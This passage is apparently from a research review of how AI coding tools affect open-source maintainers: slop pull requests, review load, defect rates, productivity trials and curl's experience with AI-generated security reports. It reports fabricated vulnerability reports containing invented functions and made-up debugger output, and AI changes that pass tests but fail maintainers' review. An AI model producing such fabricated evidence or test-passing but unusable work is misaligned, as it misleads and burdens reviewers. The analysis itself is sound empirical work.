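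*A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) found a similar drop with a different method. Over four years, it followed newcomers who took on "good first issues", tasks maintainers label as suitable for beginners. The merge rate held steady for two years and then fell from 61.9 to 42.2 percent. Measurable features of the first submission didn't predict whether a project would merge it, so it's unclear from the study whether the newcomers or the reviewers had changed. Maintainers also applied the beginner label much less often in the fourth year.

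### How far to trust the forecast

Afroz and colleagues had no comparison group because no similar projects were beyond AI's reach. Their estimate of AI's effect therefore includes everything that made 2025 different from 2023 and 2024. The researchers acknowledge that growth in GitHub's membership or other shifts in open source could explain part of the difference. Ordinary growth is a particular concern because Kibana's weekly requests had already risen by 20 percent in 2024, and a model that projects the old level forward will include further growth of that kind in the effect.

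The cut-off of 1 January 2025 is also arbitrary. Afroz and colleagues chose it because complaints about AI contributions were common by then in the blogs, Reddit threads and mailing list they studied. Developers were already using AI assistants in 2023 and 2024, so the baseline contains some AI-assisted work, which would make the estimate too small. The data stop in December 2025, before most of the growth in agents.

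To test the method, the researchers pretended that the change had happened in January 2024, when a sound method should find no effect. This placebo test found none for the total number of pull requests or the overall merge rate, which is fairly good evidence that 2025 was unusual. But it found significant effects for issues, which were evidently changing already, so their fall in 2025 can't be attributed to AI. The researchers ran the test only on the totals, so the figure of 18.18 percent for one-time contributors hasn't been checked this way.

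An issue opened in December 2025 also had less time to be resolved before the researchers collected their data than one opened in 2023. Unless they gave every issue the same length of time, the share completed would appear to drop at the end of the period even if nothing had changed, and the steepest drop did come at the end. Merge rates are less affected because projects decide on most pull requests sooner.

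The three merge rates are also inconsistent. Every contributor is either one-time or recurring, yet the overall rate fell by 1.06 percent while both groups' rates fell by more than three times as much. That can happen only if the mix shifts strongly towards the group with the higher rate, and the mix barely changed. Afroz and colleagues forecast each series separately, so the results didn't have to agree, and the directions of the changes are more believable than their exact sizes.

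### 1,786 requests marked as slop

Vanderose, Hugo Raskin and Xavier Devroey at the University of Namur looked for slop more directly. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked with a word such as "slop" or "ai spam", either in a label or by rewriting the title. They checked the 1,959 matches by hand and discarded 173, mostly because the word meant something else. The remaining 1,786 came from 76 projects.

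The earliest dates from July 2024. There were at most five a month until the late summer of 2025, then 50 in October, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May. June and July were only slightly lower. Half of the affected projects had four or fewer, while Hugging Face's transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454 and click, a Python toolkit for building command-line programs, had 291. These two projects account for about 42 percent of the total.

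The requests to these two projects came from many different accounts, 298 for transformers and 256 for click. Across all 76 projects, the typical author had sent just one marked request, although one account had sent 52.

The median request marked as slop changed 37 lines in two files, far fewer than the 400 lines that the stranger sent to the date library. Vanderose compares these requests with a 2014 study of 166,884 pull requests by Gousios and colleagues, in which the median was also one commit and two files. Projects merged about 85 percent of the requests in that study, but only 0.6 percent of those marked as slop. They closed 97.9 percent of the slop requests unmerged, half of those within about six hours. Two-thirds of the contributors had linked their slop request to an existing issue, so they were at least claiming to solve a known problem. Only 13.9 percent disclosed AI use at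 the outset.

The Namur researchers also recorded the reasons maintainers gave. The table lists the ten most common. One request can have several reasons. The last column leaves out transformers and click.

| Maintainer's reason | All projects | Without the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
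| Pointless change | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of an open request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Fix didn't solve the problem | 64 | 56 |

The paper describes most of the requests as closed or marked without explanation, but it counts 439 of 1,779, about a quarter. More than three-quarters of those were in the two largest projects. The Namur researchers think fatigue may explain the silence, since someone closing their 200th such request has little reason to write a comment. They also mention that not answering may be a deliberate policy.

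Several of the stated reasons have little to do with the quality of the code. "Looks AI to me" is a guess about where the code came from, and bots gave the same reason for another 54 requests. A new account that copies dozens of projects in a day is suspicious, but its code might still work. Only 4.1 percent of authors objected, which may mean that maintainers were usually right, that authors didn't care enough to argue, or that beginners with legitimate fixes left quietly.

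The total of 1,786 is a lower bound on what maintainers regard as slop, because the search misses bad requests that they close without a label, call "invalid" or delete. Seven of the requests vanished from GitHub while the researchers were still working through them. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) notes that a project that turns pull requests off, as GitHub now allows, drops out of every sample of new ones. Such samples may therefore miss the worst-affected projects.

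Some of the labels may be unfair, so the count isn't an objective lower bound on bad AI-generated code. Part of the rise could also come from the spread of the word "slop". A project that created a "slop" label in May 2026 may have been closing similar requests for months under another name. The search found only requests that maintainers had labelled, so the count is hard to compare with the Linux Foundation's estimate of a quarter, which covered the whole queue.

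The median of six hours to closure includes all the time between the opening and closing of a request, even hours when every maintainer is asleep, so it doesn't show how much trouble slop causes. The maintainer of the date library could spend an hour reading the 400 lines and close the request the same afternoon. Another maintainer could leave a request for three days and then reject it after looking at it for ten seconds. The second request would look worse in the records, though it took almost no work. The records also don't show how long a maintainer needed to find the good requests among the bad ones.

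### Pull requests written by agents

Researchers can identify agents' pull requests more reliably than slop, because many agents use bot accounts or leave a signature in the description. But an agent's pull request may be excellent, and someone who pastes code from a chatbot may submit slop without leaving a trace. These studies therefore measure how AI-written code fares in general.

In some settings, projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) examined pull requests meant to make software faster and found that projects merged 54.4 percent of those from agents and 73.3 percent of those from people. The agents' requests were also longer, with a median of 130.5 changed lines against 81. Projects merged the agents' accepted requests faster than people's, but that comparison leaves out the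 requests they rejected or ignored.

The gap may partly reflect who sent the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research from years before coding agents, in which projects merged 37 percent of pull requests from simple bots and 73 percent of those from people. It also cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, in which an author's earlier contact with a project improved the chance of a merge more than including tests did.

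Acceptance rates can be far higher when authors can merge their own pull requests. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) sampled 2,019 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code between May and July 2026. The developers merged 95 percent of the requests themselves, 90 percent had no approval from any other account, and the median request was open for less than half an hour. A high merge rate in this sample does not show whether a reviewer would have liked the code, since there was usually no reviewer.

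Coding agents in 2025 worked mostly for project insiders, so much of their work did not draw on the resource that slop is supposed to deplete. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) examined agents' pull requests from the first seven months of 2025 and tried to identify the person who launched each one. People with no formal connection to the project launched only 3.7 percent of them, though the person could not be identified for about a fifth. Owners and members launched 43.8 percent, compared with 27.8 percent of the pull requests that people wrote.

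The evidence suggests that AI-generated code takes slightly more review work per request, at least when a person takes part. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for code by people. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, tested one plausible cause, that reviewers might have to keep pointing agents to existing code because an agent may not know the rest of the project. Reviewers did so in at least 6.5 percent of 92,042 comments, but the extra pointing agents needed in larger projects was too small to matter in practice.

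*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared comments on pull requests by agents and by people in the same projects. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6 percent on people's pull requests. This resembles the complaint on Reddit that contributors were using reviewers to do their prompting. However, the person giving the instructions may be the developer who started the agent, in which case no work has shifted to someone else. AI tools also did much of the reviewing, and more than half of the reviewed pull requests in each group had comments only from machines.

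*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for people's requests. If projects now review agents' work as they review everyone else's, each agent request takes more of somebody's time than it did a year earlier, even if the code is better. The Claude Code sample seems to contradict this, but it counted approvals by a second account, whereas in these figures a developer who reads and comments on their own agent's work may count as a human reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' requests appear to get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether such developers are counted.

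### Defects after merging

If reviewers are too busy to read closely, the faults they miss should appear later. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests from the first half of 2025 for 30 days and looked for later ones that repaired them. They confirmed such a repair for 3.68 percent of AI agents' requests and 2.34 percent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. The difference is real but amounts to roughly one extra repair for every 75 merged requests. When agents' code needed repair, the agent that wrote the original code also wrote the repair about 70 percent of the time, which saves people some work, though someone may still have to review it.

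*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for a year. Developers and agents changed or deleted agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but at any given time they were 49 percent more likely to change an agent's line to correct something. After 180 days, bug fixes had touched 4.0 percent of agent-written lines and 2.7 percent of human-written ones. People did more than half of the bug fixing. An automatic scanner found serious security weaknesses in agents' code at 1.5 times the rate in people's.

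Agents' code needed about 6 percent more maintenance, relative to people's code, for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. Projects that review less may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that skipping review caused the extra maintenance. But it fits the commons argument, in which tired reviewers let more code through and then have more to repair.

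Agents do better on other measures. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counted reverts, in which a project undoes a change completely. Projects reverted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as those from people, and pull requests from Cognition's Devin about 1.3 times as often. Revert rates for the other three agents did not clearly differ from the rate for people.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) investigated why such studies disagree. They took 854,139 lines from 215 projects and repeated the comparison in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line when someone moves it. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub's Copilot, usually lasted longer than people's code. The result for Devin depended on whether the statistics treated each line as separate evidence, even though a single commit can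 alter hundreds of lines. When they did, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than people's, but only 3 showed this once the researchers accounted for lines being altered together.

They also found that Xia and Miller's result about corrections depends on how one identifies corrections. In their data, simple keyword rules often disagreed with human judgement, while language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and their labels closely matched a person's on 100 commits. The higher rate of corrections is therefore plausible, but another team could reasonably get a lower one.

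All these studies follow code that a project accepted, so their measures of later defects leave out time spent on code that was rejected. They would not count the hour spent on the nine short functions that the date library's maintainer rejects.

### Modest averages and strong complaints

Slop is very unevenly spread, which partly explains why maintainers write of a flood when a 6.8 percent increase in pull requests and one extra repair in 75 seem too small to justify the word. If a maintainer needs ten minutes to deal with each marked request, the 454 at transformers took about 76 hours, while the median affected project lost 45 minutes. The search found none in more than 9,900 of the 10,000 projects. An average over all of them would be close to zero and would describe neither the team at transformers nor the many maintainers who have never had the problem.

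Russo found the same unevenness in waiting times, which varied more between projects for agents' pull requests than for people's. In a project one standard deviation slower than average, the typical wait was 2.8 times as long as in an average project for an agent's pull request, and 2.2 times as long for a person's. A developer's experience of agents in one project is therefore a poor guide to agents in another, so two maintainers who disagree about AI may both be describing their own projects accurately.

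A small increase can also do lasting harm where reviewers have no time to spare. Suppose a team can review 40 requests a week and receives exactly 40. A 6.8 percent rise adds fewer than three requests a week, but the team has no time to review them. After a year, about 140 are waiting, and a new contributor waits about three and a half weeks for a review. A team with a few free hours a week would hardly notice the same increase. The 294 projects probably include teams of both kinds.

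The timing of the evidence only partly supports the maintainers' case. Afroz and colleagues' data end in 2025, and marked slop was more than five times as common in July 2026 as in January, so their averages may understate the present load. But the Reddit and Hacker News posts date from before October 2025, and the Namur search finds at most 13 marked requests in any month before then. People were complaining about slop before maintainers were labelling much of it, though labelling may have lagged behind the problem. Many of the complaints also came from workplaces, and companies usually keep their pull requests private, so these researchers couldn't count them.

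## Experiments on who gains and who pays

Project records show what changed after coding agents arrived, but not what would have happened without them. Researchers can estimate that with an experiment that randomly assigns who may use AI. A natural experiment, in which an outside event gives AI to some developers and not others, comes close. Researchers have used both methods to test the two halves of the commons argument, that people who write code with AI benefit and that others are worse off as a result. Much of the evidence on benefits is from 2025 and 2026, but the best evidence on reviewers is from 2021 and 2022, when AI could complete a line or a function but not prepare a whole pull request.

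### Time saved by authors

The best-known trial found that AI slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports the trial, in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the tools of February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

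That error is a reason to doubt self-reported savings, including the 52 percent in the Linux Foundation's survey. But the trial provides little evidence about the stranger who sends the date library a pull request without reading it first. METR's developers knew their projects well and probably did much of the checking themselves. If checking uses up the time that AI saves, an author gains mainly by leaving the checking to the reviewer. The trial did not measure reviewers' time, so it does not test the commons claim.

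The slowdown finding is also out of date. In August 2025 METR began a larger trial, in which many developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI (range: 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time (range: 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may not have saved either group any time.

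METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI would halve the time for two and make no difference to the other eight. If the developer holds back those two, the trial will show no saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this explanation in METR's data. AI made developers about 6 percent faster overall, but 12 percent faster on tasks where they had predicted a large saving.

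METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers had trouble recording their hours when they worked on something else while an agent ran.

### More pull requests at Microsoft

Companies can observe far more developers than METR could recruit. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, in which AI assistance increased completed tasks by 26 percent. Less experienced developers gained more. However, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that such studies tested older tools, which completed code or answered questions.

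*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied the newer generation of tools at Microsoft, following engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of 5 January 2026. Like Afroz and colleagues, the researchers compared actual pull requests with a forecast, but they based theirs partly on engineers who never used either tool. This removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone at the company.

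The engineers merged 24 percent more pull requests than forecast (range 14.5 to 33.7 percent). Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran a placebo test for October 2025 and found no effect. The gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. In an earlier study by He and colleagues, the gains from Cursor in open-source projects had disappeared by the third month.

This is good evidence that authors gain, though not as good as a randomised trial. The engineers chose to use the agents, and some may have done so because they had a busy project ahead. Engineers can also raise their pull request count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, as they acknowledge.

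An earlier analysis, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer's weeks of heaviest Copilot use with the same person's weeks without it. The engineers completed 40.5 percent more pull requests in the heavy weeks for the same measured effort, so longer hours don't explain the difference, though easier tasks might.

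Neither Microsoft study measured the extra work for reviewers. If a team's pull requests rise from 100 to 124 a week and each takes an hour to review, the team spends another 24 hours a week reviewing. To avoid that increase, each review would have to take 19 percent less time. Developers who use agents may do some of the extra reviewing, since one engineer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that they could review other people's pull requests while their own agent worked.

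### Stronger models and larger claims

A better model doesn't necessarily produce more finished work, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. The study compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. It used a method called difference in differences:

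effect = (change among Fable 5 users) − (change among the other developers)

Comparing the two groups cancels out anything that affects both equally. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, but the plausible range was from a 1.4-point fall to a 4.3-point rise. When developers moved to newer models at other times in 2026, they merged 2.4 percent more pull requests per week, with a range from 4.9 percent fewer to 10.2 percent more.

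The study suggests that developers mostly gave agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a new model may add few pull requests to the review queue, even though the arrival of agents added many. This weakens the idea that each improvement in AI makes the commons problem worse. The study doesn't show whether a stronger model's code is easier to review, because developers merged nearly all of the sampled pull requests themselves.

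Other estimates of authors' gains are much larger but less reliable. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and infers that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which would be wrong if agents had padded it.

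In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the value AI added of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

Epoch AI, a research institute, asked AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to hand-write merged changes to OpenAI's Codex project. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work, so a colleague reviewing that day's output would receive more than three working days' worth of code.

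### Copilot and the reviewers

Two research teams used the introduction of GitHub's Copilot to study how developers' use of AI affects other people. Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, had GitHub's own data on which projects had developers who used Copilot. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, could not see who used it, so they relied on its preview version officially supporting only five programming languages. Both papers distinguish core developers, who do most of the work on a project, from peripheral ones.

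| | Song and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 7,637 active open-source projects | 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft |
| Period | January 2021 to December 2022 | July 2020 to July 2022 |
| Comparison group | Projects that did not use Copilot | Projects in languages such as C++ and Java, which the preview did not officially support |
| Pull requests | 5.9% more merged | 4.3% more submitted |
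| Extra work | 8% longer to merge each request, with 6.5% more comments | 2.4% more changes to requests after submission |
| Core developers | Gained more than others and completed more reviews | Made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more requests |
| Peripheral developers | Contributed more, but their requests took longer to merge | The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits |

The results of Song and colleagues support the claim that other people take on extra work, but not that the outcome is a tragedy of the commons. More people joined the discussion of each merged request, and each wrote more comments. With 5.9 percent more requests and 6.5 percent more comments on each, the projects had roughly 13 percent more comments to write and read. Core developers completed more reviews, both in total and per person.

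The projects still merged more pull requests. The number merged within one day rose by 3.5 percent, and the number merged within ten days rose by 5.1 percent. Total bug reports increased, but bug reports per merged pull request did not. In terms of Hardin's pasture, the herdsmen added cows and everyone had to work harder, but the pasture produced more.

The 8 percent increase is in elapsed time, which could mean more hours of work or just more waiting. The measure also leaves out rejected requests, so the study could have missed much of the harm from slop, though there was probably less slop at the time.

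Xu and colleagues found that the least active contributors wrote more while the most active reviewed more and wrote less, which is the most direct support for the commons argument. Their figure of 19 percent fewer commits by core developers is consistent with the main regression, which uses logarithms. The estimated effect for a core developer is 0.142 − 0.357 = −0.215, and *e*^(−0.215) − 1 is about −19 percent. The paper also reports a 42.9 percent fall relative to other contributors, but that calculation omits a minus sign, and the correct figure is about 30 percent.

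Extra reviewing is unlikely to explain the whole fall in commits. Before Copilot, the average core developer made 976 commits and reviewed 166 pull requests a year. Xu and colleagues estimate that Copilot led to about ten more reviews and 164 fewer commits a year. If each review took an hour, the extra reviews would take about ten hours, which is hardly enough to displace 164 commits. The number of pull requests core developers opened did not change significantly relative to other contributors, so they may have grouped their work into larger commits.

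Regression to the mean could also explain part of the pattern. The researchers classified people as core developers if they were in the most active quarter before Copilot arrived. Some of them were having an unusually busy year and would have slowed down anyway, just as some of the least active would have become busier. The main equation may not remove this effect, because it has no separate term for how the most active developers in the comparison group changed over time. Regression to the mean would not explain why core developers reviewed more, so that finding is more believable. But the difference in reviewing between core and other developers is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent.

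The measure of extra changes is also of little use for telling who does the extra work. It counts commits added to a pull request after submission, which the pull request's author normally makes. The reviewer has to ask for the changes and check them, but the author does some of the work caused by the poor first version.

The two studies disagree about who gained most, possibly because they measured different things. Song and colleagues counted merged pull requests in projects whose developers were known to use Copilot, while the 19 percent fall is in commits by people who may not have used it. A third natural experiment, which *AI and jobs* (2025) summarises, found that developers with access to Copilot moved time from project management to coding. This shift could harm a project if nobody else took over the management, but it doesn't fit the claim that developers are giving up coding to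 deal with other people's contributions.

All three studies predate agents that can write a pull request from a single instruction. They show that a fairly weak tool could already create extra work for reviewers. The burden could be larger now because authors produce more code, or smaller because AI also helps with reviewing.

### Tidy code that a maintainer would reject

Comparisons of AI-written and human-written code often find that the AI code is less bloated, contrary to the forum posters' complaints. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that human-written code was more complex and had more maintainability problems. The AI-generated code was more repetitive, often contained unused parts and leftover debugging instructions, and had more high-severity security vulnerabilities.

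*What is the Difference Between Me and You* (2026) compared human and AI code in Python, Java and C. It found that functions written by every AI model it tested had about half as many lines as human ones and about half the cyclomatic complexity, which is a count of the separate paths through a function. A function with one yes-or-no decision has two paths, and a second decision adds a third.

Short functions don't necessarily make a pull request easy to review. Each of the nine functions sent to the date library would score well on both measures, but the maintainer still had to read them all. These comparisons therefore weaken the claim that AI-written code is worse in general, but they don't measure the work of reviewing it. The security findings do support the commons argument, because users bear the harm if a vulnerability gets through review.

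Asking maintainers whether they would accept a change comes closer to measuring that burden. METR (2026) studied changes that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real problems from open-source projects and grades solutions with automated tests. The Decoder reported that four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. According to daily.dev, their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the original problem.

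These agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human contributors usually do, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Passing the tests didn't make a change ready to merge, which matters for the commons argument because an author who submits whatever passes leaves a good deal of the work to the reviewer.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the same question. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks written by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each. A change has to work, follow the project's style, include good tests and change only what was requested. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that grading combines hidden tests with a list of criteria written by a maintainer, so no maintainer has to read each new answer.

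METR found a success rate of one half among changes that passed the tests, which wouldn't create a tragedy of the commons by itself. In the earlier worked example, a useful submission was worth 5 hours to the project and a review took 1 hour, so the project would gain an average of 1.5 hours per submission if half were useful. It would gain more if authors discarded the bad half before review. METR's result therefore supports the claim that unchecked code shifts work to reviewers, but it doesn't show how often authors submit code without checking it.

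### Learning to judge code

Future reviewers need to learn to recognise bad code, and AI may make that harder. Baltes and colleagues cite Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) to warn that AI use can impair learning. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) also describe it as evidence that AI built to complete tasks can harm the learning of new skills. Their own experiment instead tested whether people understand the particular code they have just produced with AI.

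In one experiment, 54 computer science students each used one of two tools, assigned at random and both based on GPT-4.1, an older model. One was an agent that edited the student's files. The other was a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone had 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to look at it, apart from any snippets in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help.

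The agent users finished the first task faster and more accurately than the chatbot users but understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.8 would put the average agent user below about 79 percent of the chatbot users. The agent users also did little better at adding features, although they started with better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of that code, the agent users did worse.

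This supports the commons argument regardless of what happens to the next generation of experts. A contributor who doesn't understand a pull request can't answer the reviewer's questions, so the reviewer has to work out the answers. The students who pasted in the instructions or accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand the least. They resemble the contributors who forward a reviewer's comments to an AI tool.

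The experiment also supports the idea that AI has made it harder to judge contributors by their code. Among the chatbot users, students with more background knowledge wrote better first versions. But among the agent users, novices' code was as accurate as experts', even though the novices understood it less well.

It is less certain whether such effects reduce the future supply of reviewers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and people asked more often when help was easier to get. But people who found the puzzles difficult may have been more likely to ask, and solving puzzles for an hour is very different from becoming an experienced programmer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled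 studies repeatedly find that people perform better while using AI, but that their ability to work alone doesn't improve or declines. It doesn't treat this as proof that AI is eroding skills across whole professions.

The students in these experiments will themselves have to relearn what they missed, and the experiments do not show that the loss falls on anyone else. It would be a commons problem if employers relied on one another to train reviewers, but none of the experiments tested whether they do.

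Some people also seem to use AI without falling behind. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite programming competitions. This is probably a selection effect, because qualifying favours people who have acquired the skill themselves. If so, employers and projects could still identify capable reviewers by testing them without AI, even if fewer people passed.

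## Case histories: from false reports to accurate ones

Few of the experiments followed the same maintainers while the tools improved. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the data-transfer tool curl, has kept something close to such a record by regularly writing about the security reports curl receives and how useful they turn out to be. In about a year and a half, curl's maintainers went from receiving reports of nonexistent flaws to receiving more reports of real ones than they could comfortably handle.

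### Invented flaws

Phones, cars, televisions and servers contain perhaps 30 billion copies of curl, so its maintainers drop other work when someone reports a security flaw. In April 2019 they started a bug bounty through HackerOne, a site that handles such reports. It paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 it had paid a little over $90,000 for reports of 81 genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025).

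By then only about 5 percent of that year's reports had proved genuine. Stenberg classed about 20 percent as AI slop. Most of the rest were also mistaken or trivial, and he often suspected that AI had been used but couldn't tell for sure.

A report from May 2025 claimed a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts Stenberg's description of it at the FOSDEM conference. The report looked thorough, with a demonstration of the attack, a description of the test machine and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But the function it described as faulty does not exist in curl. Stenberg's slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), add that the crash doesn't happen and that the debugger session, including its processor values, was made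 up.

Stenberg admitted to wasting far too much time on this report. Debugger output is normally a reason to take a report seriously, because producing it used to require a real crash. Here it added to the wasted time, because somebody had to work out why they couldn't reproduce the crash.

Each report took three or four of the seven people on curl's security team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Since one report in 20 was genuine, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single report of an invented flaw could take up all of that time.

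The team tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. It asked reporters to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat. Stenberg also considered charging a refundable fee, but thought it hostile for an open project and didn't want to manage the money.

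In the same months, AI was also finding real bugs in curl. In the 17 October issue of his newsletter *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2025) reported that the team had worked through 809 possible problems from two AI analysis tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15 percent, or roughly 120, were real bugs. The rest were false alarms, but Stenberg was pleased with the results and kept working with the people behind both tools. Maintainers seem to tolerate a high error rate more easily when they have agreed to look at a list and know whom to ask about it.

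### The end of the bounty

At FOSDEM, Stenberg estimated that only one report in 20 or 30 now described a real security flaw, down from one in six. He estimated that 30 to 70 percent of reports were slop, a wide range because he often couldn't tell. The bounty had officially ended the day before, on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called the decision "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

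The first results were contradictory. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Later that month, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". But the team had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when the payments stopped, and he suspected that some senders hadn't found the new address yet.

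GitHub didn't suit the team because it sent confidential reports in full by email and gave the team no way to publish invalid reports or label them as slop. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

After the bounty ended, the number of reports rose to about twice the 2025 rate, while the slop almost disappeared. The rise suggests that money had not been the main attraction. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities in April at 15 to 16 percent, about the same as before AI. Removing the reward may have discouraged the worst reporters, but better tools probably did more. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trends, and they are unlikely to have all just ended a bounty.

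People sent curl more reports than ever when it paid nothing for them, so its experience only modestly supports the idea that incentives such as bounties cause the overload.

### Better reports and less time

The improvement in quality did not reduce the number of reports that were not vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 18 April, a report was arriving every 20 hours on average. The next table combines that rate with the shares of genuine reports.

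| | First half of 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | About 2 | About 8.4 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15–16% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities a week | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Other reports a week | 1.9 | 7.1 |

The share of genuine reports tripled, but the team still had to reject or reclassify nearly four times as many reports each week. It also had about 13 times as many real vulnerabilities to fix and announce. By November, Stenberg (2026) had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year, as many as the bounty had produced in more than six years.

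A good report can also take longer to deal with than a bad one. Stenberg (2026) put the work at hours to days per issue in slides presented in October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The team has to understand the problem, decide whether it endangers anyone, and then write a fix, which is usually the quick part. A report about an invented function is easier to dismiss than one about a real fault that appears only under an unusual combination of settings.

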